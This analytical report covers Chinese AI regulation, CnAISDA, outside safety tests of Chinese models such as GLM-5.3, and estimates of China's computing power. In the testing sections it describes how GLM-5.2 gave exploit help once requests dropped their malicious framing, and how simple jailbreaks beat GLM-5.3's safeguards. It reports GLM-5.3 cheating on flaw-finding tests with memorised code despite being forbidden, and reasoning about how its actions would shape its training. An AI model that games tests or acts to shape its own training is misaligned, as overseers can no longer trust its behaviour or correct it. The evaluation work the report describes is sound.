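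The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there try out the model and forward the application to the CAC in Beijing for a decision. An approved service receives a filing number, which it must display. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model can usually register locally through a simpler process. The procedure works much like licensing, although the word "filing" suggests a notification. Chambers warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not completed it, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content.

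This procedure mostly tests content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes inciting subversion or separatism, terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. None concerns whether a model can help to build a weapon or evade human control. TC260-003 does advise providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for them.

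The Carnegie Endowment found that China's earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media also began with the Party's long-standing worries about online content.

The exemption for models that the public cannot use makes sense if the aim is to control what people read, but much less if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without filing anything. However, the CAC now has staff, procedures and the power to keep a model off the market. Screening models for help with biological weapons would mainly require new test questions and people qualified to judge the answers, which is much easier than creating a regulator from nothing.

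The measures also show why analysts should check which version they are reading. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. English-language articles about the draft are still online, and anyone who relies on them will think the rules are stricter than they are.

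### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre, released a new version of the framework, which names nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it with the first version, from 2024, and find that it covers catastrophic risks and open-weight models much more fully.

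The framework warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from AI systems, particularly from systems that retrieve documents to help answer a question. Its remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. It describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, meaning that the knowledge spreads to the wrong people. An analyst who searches the text for "loss of control" could easily mistake this passage for a warning about AI that escapes human supervision.

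The framework covers that danger separately, in an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix lists human control as its first principle and calls for a control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". It doesn't explain how a circuit breaker would work against a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or who would decide to use it. It is even vaguer about open-weight models. It predicts that criminals will find it easier to train malicious ones, and its countermeasure is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying.

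The framework is not binding. A Chinese developer that trains on weapons data and installs no circuit breaker may break other rules, but ignoring the framework is not itself a violation. The framework also gives regulators no new powers. In this respect it resembles the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. They have some evidence for this. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first version of the framework, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the labelling standards are weak evidence that China will soon require tests for biological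 misuse, because the CAC already had its own reasons to want labels, and labels cost developers little. Tests for biological misuse would be harder to design and could delay products.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and MOST published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract, according to a ministry statement about an earlier revision, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The catalogue does not describe how officials review licence applications. CSET, which translated the 2025 edition, points out that other laws and regulations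 cover this, so an analyst who reads only the catalogue will not learn how hard a licence is to get.

The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". They also include AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The restricted items include designs for AI chips with stacked or side-by-side components. For models, the outright ban seems to depend on the training data and the customer, so dangerous abilities alone would not bring a model under it.

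The export controls have wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but foreign customers could keep using the model through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls don't cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

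The treatment of new open-weight models is the most important open question for AI safety. Models that anyone can already download are exempt, but a model awaiting release is not yet public, and the promise of simpler licensing suggests that publishing it could sometimes require a licence. If so, the ministry could block the release of a dangerous model, which no other Chinese rule clearly allows, but little would change if it approved such releases automatically. Officials also have to decide which data count as nationally sensitive and how to distinguish "core" models, which an industry researcher told Global Times would be prohibited, from "important" ones, which would be restricted.

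Public comments closed on 15 November. Most of the draft is only a proposal until the final list takes effect, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day it was published.

The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. That example is unusually specific, and the ministry gave it while Chinese officials were worrying about the hacking abilities of American models. But the same draft also protects solar cell technology in which Chinese firms lead the world, and Chinese analysts described the draft as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country. When the ministry discussed possible limits with Alibaba and other companies in July, the research firm Trivium China said Beijing's priorities included both the competitiveness of Chinese models and security risk.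 Both motives are probably real, and the final rules on open-weight releases should show which is stronger.

### "Safety" or "security"?

The Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice can change what readers think is being promised. In English writing on AI, "safety" usually suggests accidents, dangerous abilities and loss of control, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and threats to the state.

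The Central Committee's decision of July 2024, for example, called for a 人工智能安全监管制度, which has two correct translations. "A system for supervising AI safety" sounds like a plan to test frontier models, while "a system for supervising AI security" could mean protecting the state from hostile uses of AI, including political speech. The context helps somewhat, because the decision listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations.

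Analysts use different English names for Framework 2.0, so readers might think there are two frameworks. Sheehan and Singer follow the official English title, "AI Safety Governance Framework". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, whose text begins with the stray words "ChatGPT said", uses "Security" instead of "Safety".

Official translators are no more consistent. In the English version of a document that CnAISDA presented in Paris in February 2025, one paragraph urges governments to improve "AI safety" and then calls for "international AI security research networks". The Chinese version uses the same word, anquan, in both places. An English reader would reasonably conclude that the networks were for cybersecurity, so a government might send the wrong experts to discuss them.

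A similar problem arises with anquan pinggu (安全评估) in the generative AI measures, which is usually translated as "security assessment". If a translator writes "safety assessment", an AI researcher may think it tests for dangerous capabilities, when it mostly concerns content. Neither translation is wrong, but readers can't learn from either one what the company has to test.

Anquan (安全) can mean either safety or security, so experienced readers look at the words around it. Neirong anquan (内容安全) is content security, and wangluo anquan (网络安全) is cybersecurity. Shikong (失控) means loss of control and is much less ambiguous. When the context doesn't make the meaning of anquan clear, some analysts, including Singer and colleagues, write "safety/security", which is ugly but preserves the ambiguity of the original.

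### Where CnAISDA came from

The name of CnAISDA, the body that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, also changes with the language. The English name calls it an "association" and puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name calls it a "network" and puts "development" first. Singer and colleagues suspect that the word order was chosen to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

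Their 2025 study for Carnegie shows what analysts can learn about an institution that publishes little. They conducted dozens of interviews, surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, and traced CnAISDA to a small group of scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. These scientists gained standing in China partly by taking part in debates abroad. In 2023, Chinese researchers signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and China joined the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes.

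Several Chinese experts publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organisations and websites that seemed intended to claim the role. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one eventually used. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It included most of the rivals, so the government did not have to choose between them.

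CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, whose telephone number and address are at the university. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua, are among the network's leading figures. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the network's launch, but its website does not mention her. Another member, an industrial research centre under MIIT, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it handles administration or represents industry.

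CnAISDA's main function is to speak for China abroad, and it also advises the government. Its website existed only in English. Some members test AI models, but the network itself did not appear to do so or to have its own staff or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees.

Singer and colleagues could not establish how CnAISDA relates to the government. Fu wrote that it had government support, and they found this credible, but they could not identify the responsible ministry, though they suggested it might be the NDRC. They also could not tell whether CnAISDA would ever do more than its members already did. These gaps matter because a foreign government that wants to negotiate about frontier AI needs to know whether its counterparts can commit anyone in the Chinese government to an agreement. Interviews are also weak evidence on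 such questions, because people who helped build an organisation tend to describe it as important, and officials who opposed it are less likely to talk to researchers from a foreign think tank.

### How serious is Beijing about severe risks?

Analysts broadly agree that Chinese leaders put economic development first, but disagree about why officials are issuing more warnings about AI. Some see real concern about catastrophe, while others see mainly diplomacy or an extension of the Party's political control.

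The argument that China's concern about AI risk is real rests on documents and events aimed at a Chinese audience. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary cited "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. TC260 and CNCERT-CC released Framework 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly, which met a week later, would have been a better place for propaganda. At the Assembly, China promoted a plan to spread the use of AI. For these reasons Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use. China Daily (2025) also quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote on the CAC's website that the framework is meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

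This evidence shows that severe risks have reached the leadership's agenda and that people near the regulators take them seriously, but not how much growth the leaders would give up to reduce them. "Risks and challenges" is also a stock phrase in Party documents, and in the Politburo's summary it could mean runaway AI, unemployment or dissent.

CnAISDA is the best evidence for the diplomatic explanation. A government mainly worried about its own models would probably have given its institute testers and money before an English website. Singer and colleagues believe the experts involved are sincere, but think the government's support probably came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. The first version of the framework was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to its drafters, who also supplied an official English translation. In November 2026,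 lawmakers ratified an international AI organisation while the domestic AI law still had no official draft, which also supports the diplomatic explanation.

However, a government can join a discussion for prestige and later act on what it learns there. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed domestic safety commitments inspired by an international set agreed in Seoul in 2024. These commitments are voluntary, but they are domestic, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to impress foreigners.

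Analysts who emphasise political control have the strongest evidence on binding law. Sheehan and Singer, despite taking the framework seriously, write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The tests for the generative AI measures and the publicly known enforcement both support this. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the AI generated. There is no known case of the authorities punishing a developer because a model could help to make a weapon.

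Concern for political control and fear of catastrophe overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI which escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power therefore has a selfish reason to want working circuit breakers, and a foreign government could cooperate with it on them without sharing its motives. Analysts make a mistake when they infer from the censorship rules that Beijing will never act on severe risks, or from Framework 2.0 that it already has.

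The three explanations fit different institutions. Political control best explains the CAC's binding rules, and diplomacy best explains why the government backed CnAISDA. Real concern is most visible among scientists, advisers and the people who write standards. As of December 2026, they have gotten severe risks included in influential documents, but have not secured a general requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

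Some future decisions would help to settle the dispute. The most informative would be a rule requiring companies to test models they use only internally. The public never sees what such models write, so censorship gives the authorities no reason to regulate them. A decision by the CAC to hold back a commercially valuable model because it could help someone produce a pathogen, even though its political answers were acceptable, would be almost as informative. The best evidence against the diplomatic explanation would be money and staff for testing inside China, especially if they continued after foreign interest faded. The authorities might do some of this in secret, so the absence of public cases proves little. An official draft of the AI law would be easier to judge, because analysts could check whether it attaches penalties to severe risks or only to forbidden content.

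## What can outsiders learn about safety work at Chinese AI companies?

Outsiders can learn a lot about how Chinese AI models behave, but not much about what happens inside the companies that make them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released open-weight models, which outsiders can test on their own hardware. Researchers depend mostly on what a company chooses to publish for information about its own tests, security and decisions.

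| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers and model reports | Training methods, problems the developers met, selected test results | Companies leave out what they don't want to advertise |
| Risk frameworks and voluntary commitments | What a company has promised to test for and how it says it will respond | A promise is not proof of compliance |
| Outside tests of open-weight models | How a released model behaves, including under attack | The tests usually come after release and cover only the model |
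| Job advertisements | Which skills a company wants and what the staff will do | Posts may stay empty, and anquan staff may work on censorship or cybersecurity |
| Interviews and speeches | Reasons, internal disagreements, who makes decisions | Speakers protect their employers and avoid contradicting the Party |

### What the companies publish

Companies publish technical reports mainly to show how good their models are. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model of that name, opens with a chart comparing the model with rivals on eight tests of reasoning, coding and work as an agent. None of the eight measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can infer little from this about whether Z.ai ran such tests, because companies lead with the scores that attract customers.

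Some safety work looks like ordinary engineering. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent this, since customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its results. The same methods also bear on whether a more capable model would deceive its supervisors, so an analyst who searches only for papers with "safety" in the title will miss relevant work.

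A risk framework names the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the steps it will take if it finds them. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In China, 17 companies have signed domestic safety commitments, and Scott Singer has written of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues, however, that the Party's goals for AI constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that some of what the state means by safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a fair warning about the word "safety", but it doesn't tell us whether a particular company checks if its models can help with pathogens.

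The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework with Concordia AI in 2025. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It sets a yellow line, beyond which developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict use, and a red line, beyond which they should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested recent frontier models, none crossed a red line. It later found that false material in only 1 to 5 percent of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. So some people in China can test for severe risks. However, the laboratory does not decide what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases, and its framework is not evidence that those companies respect its red lines.

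Speeches are an even weaker guide to practice. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, illustrates the problem. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development. Yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, says similar things, but his laboratory does much of China's best work on dangerous abilities, a difference that an analyst could not have guessed from their speeches alone.

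Job advertisements can help show what a company's new safety team works on. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. A department implies staff and a budget, but "safety" could refer to fraud, political content or biological weapons. An advertisement for a microbiologist would be much better evidence of work on biological weapons than the announcement.

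### Tests of released models

Some outside testing takes place in China. *ChinAI #351* describes how the think tank CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Because the think tank is affiliated with the state, it has little reason to invent such a result.

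Concordia AI monitors models from 15 leading developers in several countries. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced the project, which tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Such an index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their developers are doing more safety work.

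The US government's tests are more detailed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its job also includes advancing American leadership in AI, so it is not neutral, but it publishes its methods. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar overall to an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

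CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the result of a safeguard test depends on how the requests are framed. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, without the malicious framing, and it never refused. An attacker who leaves out the motive can therefore get help that the model would otherwise withhold.

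GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measures willingness to help, not how useful the help would be. The model also resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that try to hijack an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts GLM-5.2 far behind on safety, which oversimplifies CAISI's results.

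CAISI ran Z.ai's downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the safeguards of American models with the companies' extra filters switched on. This comparison is reasonable for anyone worried about attackers, who can also download the weights, but it is a poor measure of how well Z.ai protects its own online service, which may have filters that CAISI did not test.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had it attack a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole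 attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

The two institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. In principle, tests at that stage can still inform a decision about release.

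### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai is a good company to examine because outsiders tested its next model, GLM-5.3, from several angles. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 and launched it in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company initially held back the weights because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai wanted safety tests first. By 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, and anyone can now download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

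Z.ai worked with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, and they reportedly found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which reads much like a press release, calls this red-teaming. In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to make it misbehave. Here the testers used the model to attack software, which measures the model's abilities but not its safeguards.

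Independent tests support Z.ai's claims about those abilities. The company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a test of exploit development, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability had more than doubled, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

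Irregular also found a problem that affects many such tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It can spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it.

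The most damaging result for Z.ai's safeguards comes from a study published by Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against protected versions of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic benefits when customers distrust a cheaper rival, but anyone can repeat its tests on GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks, but the two teams used different methods on different models, so their results don't establish that Z.ai's safeguards got worse within three months.

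An outsider can infer from this record that someone at Z.ai has the authority to delay a release over dangerous abilities, and that the company eventually judged the remaining risk acceptable. The delay may also have given software makers time to fix some of the flaws. Z.ai may have put little effort into refusals because users can remove them from an open-weight model. These are all guesses about motives.

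The government's role is just as uncertain. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials saw no unacceptable risk in them. That follows only if officials had examined the models for dangerous abilities, but the CAC's standard tests mostly concern content.

The published accounts leave the main questions about Z.ai's process unanswered: which test result would have stopped the release, whether the safety tests covered biological weapons or loss of control, whether the company changed the model because of what it found, and who made the final decision.

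### What open weights leave hidden

Open weights give testers unusual freedom to run a model thousands of times, read its reasoning, remove its safeguards and check one another's results. CAISI, for instance, reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. But testers usually get the weights when everyone else does. By then, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, the release is irreversible, so testing can warn defenders but can't prevent the release.

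The weights are also only the end product. Testers can't tell from them what an earlier version did during training or which stronger models the company uses internally. Nor can they tell how well the company protects those models from theft, how carefully it decides what to release, or whether an agent has ever caused damage on its network.

A discovery by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, shows where this limit lies. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might influence training and so shape future models. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

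GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals intact, and act on them after release. The researchers were not trying to provoke this reasoning, and found it in tests that never mentioned training.

Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit arose during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. To confirm this, someone would need to search Z.ai's training records. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone when the reasoning began, how common it was in training, or whether Z.ai's staff noticed it.

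OpenAI has published examples of the same kind of reasoning from training one of its internal models. Some contain requests to the developers to exclude the model's outputs from training. Outsiders could not have found these examples themselves. They depend on OpenAI to choose them fairly, but they at least know that the company looked for this kind of reasoning.

### How much more do American companies disclose?

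The leading American companies publish more about their internal tests than Chinese companies do, but nationality does not fully explain the difference. The *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, compares companies from both countries. It notes that Z.ai and Elon Musk's xAI had begun to share more about how they assess risks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. It also finds that Meta's framework sets the trigger for action too high and does not make clear who decides.

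Google DeepMind has disclosed information about Gemini 2.5 Pro of a kind that is missing for GLM-5.3. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the company's critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and the company responded by testing more often and introducing protections sooner. Outsiders can compare the threshold, the result and the response, although Google DeepMind set the threshold and ran the tests.

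American companies' disclosures have gaps too. Meta deliberately withholds some details of how it defines its thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The institute's reviewers also judged that companies' tests covered too few risks and that external reviews were far from independent. Outsiders know little about security and incidents at most American companies either, and they can't download the best American models to check the companies' claims.

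The more often companies publish the safety work they do, the more strongly a company's silence suggests that it did none. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 test whether their models could help with biological weapons. If 90 percent of those 50 publish the fact, 5 test without saying so, and a silent company has about a 9 percent chance of having tested (5 of 55). If only 40 percent publish, 30 test without saying so, and the chance is about 38 percent (30 of 80). Chinese companies file test results with the CAC and have had less practice at publishing risk reports, so their silence is probably weaker evidence of not testing than an American company's.

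Public evidence of a company's safety work can change quickly. In July 2026, CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber test results for GLM-5.2. The following month, Z.ai published such results for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights because of the model's abilities. The company may have been testing all along, or may have started only when the model became too capable to leave untested.

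## How is China's AI computing power estimated?

Chinese AI companies seldom disclose how many chips they use, and companies with diverted chips have good reason to hide them. Analysts estimate the country's total by adding up four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, diverted chips, and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent through remote access. Company accounts give a fair idea of domestic production and legal imports. Diverted and rented chips are much harder to count, and they probably make up almost half of the total, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

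AI chips differ so much in computing power that analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 and Nvidia's newer B200 as 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China, counts as 0.15. American regulators use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

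### The four sources

The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and share prospectuses |
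| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Indictments and journalism, fed into a simulation |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres and tenders, fed into a simulation |

ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. Adding the four lower ends and the four upper ends separately gives almost exactly this range. That makes it too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. Some errors may offset each other, since a company that can't get diverted chips has more reason to rent. The count also doesn't account for chips that have burned out.

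### How many chips can Chinese factories make?

A foundry cuts each wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. The yield is the share of dies that work. Many AI chips combine two dies in one package, so the basic formula is:

chips made = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Suppose, for illustration, that a foundry processes 10,000 wafers a month, gets 80 dies from each, and puts two dies in each chip. It can supply 120,000 chips a month at a yield of 30 percent (10,000 × 80 × 0.3 ÷ 2) and 200,000 at 50 percent.

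The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can hold output below both results, because the company needs enough memory as well as enough dies to finish each chip. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM and the company can get only 400,000 usable stacks a month, it can finish only 50,000 chips a month at either yield. The better yield would just leave it with 300,000 spare dies a month instead of 140,000.

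Yield is hard to observe from outside. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC with comparable technology. Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In its 2026 study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI calculates that if a 137-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 70 percent, an 800-square-millimetre die with the same density of defects has a yield of 12 percent (0.7 to the power of 800/137). By the same calculation, the 665-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 910C would have a yield of about 18 percent, and the 400-square-millimetre dies of its successor, the Ascend 950, about 35 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

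The formula also doesn't account for timing. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar technology at TSMC, so a production line that opens in the summer produces no finished chips that year. Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay for HBM and treats published capacity figures as year-end rates. These two assumptions alone cut by three quarters its estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM.

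### Estimates for SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC also makes phone processors, and SemiAnalysis's main scenario needs at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips. With the illustrative 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 30 percent, 20,000 wafers a month would still be enough for 2.9 million two-die chips a year.

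Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about half as many, 1.5 million in 2026, mainly because of memory. It builds the figure from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or obtained illegally in 2025 |
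| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM obtained illegally in 2026 |

Huawei avoids the HBM limit for half of its chips by using other memory, but as a result the 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the older 910C. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The two 950DT figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers the illegal supply from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also doubtful, because Downing found no Chinese manufacturer producing HBM in volume as late as November 2026.

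Estimates of Huawei's output often disagree because they count different things:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, all Ascend chips | 507,000 | 805,000 (projected) | – |
| Epoch AI, all Ascend chips | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's plan according to Bloomberg, 910C only | – | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei's plan according to Bloomberg, dies | – | – | up to 1.6 million |

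IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats the Bloomberg figures. At two dies per chip, the 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips, so they don't confirm Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. The 950PR probably explains part of the gap. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, which better supports Epoch AI's figure.

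For later years, the estimates depend on how fast CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65 to 75 percent of the resulting HBM, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers need it too. It concludes that Huawei could use Chinese HBM alone to make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

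More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can offer Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is about 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, which would leave its total output about 100 times as large as Huawei's.

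### An estimate that was too low

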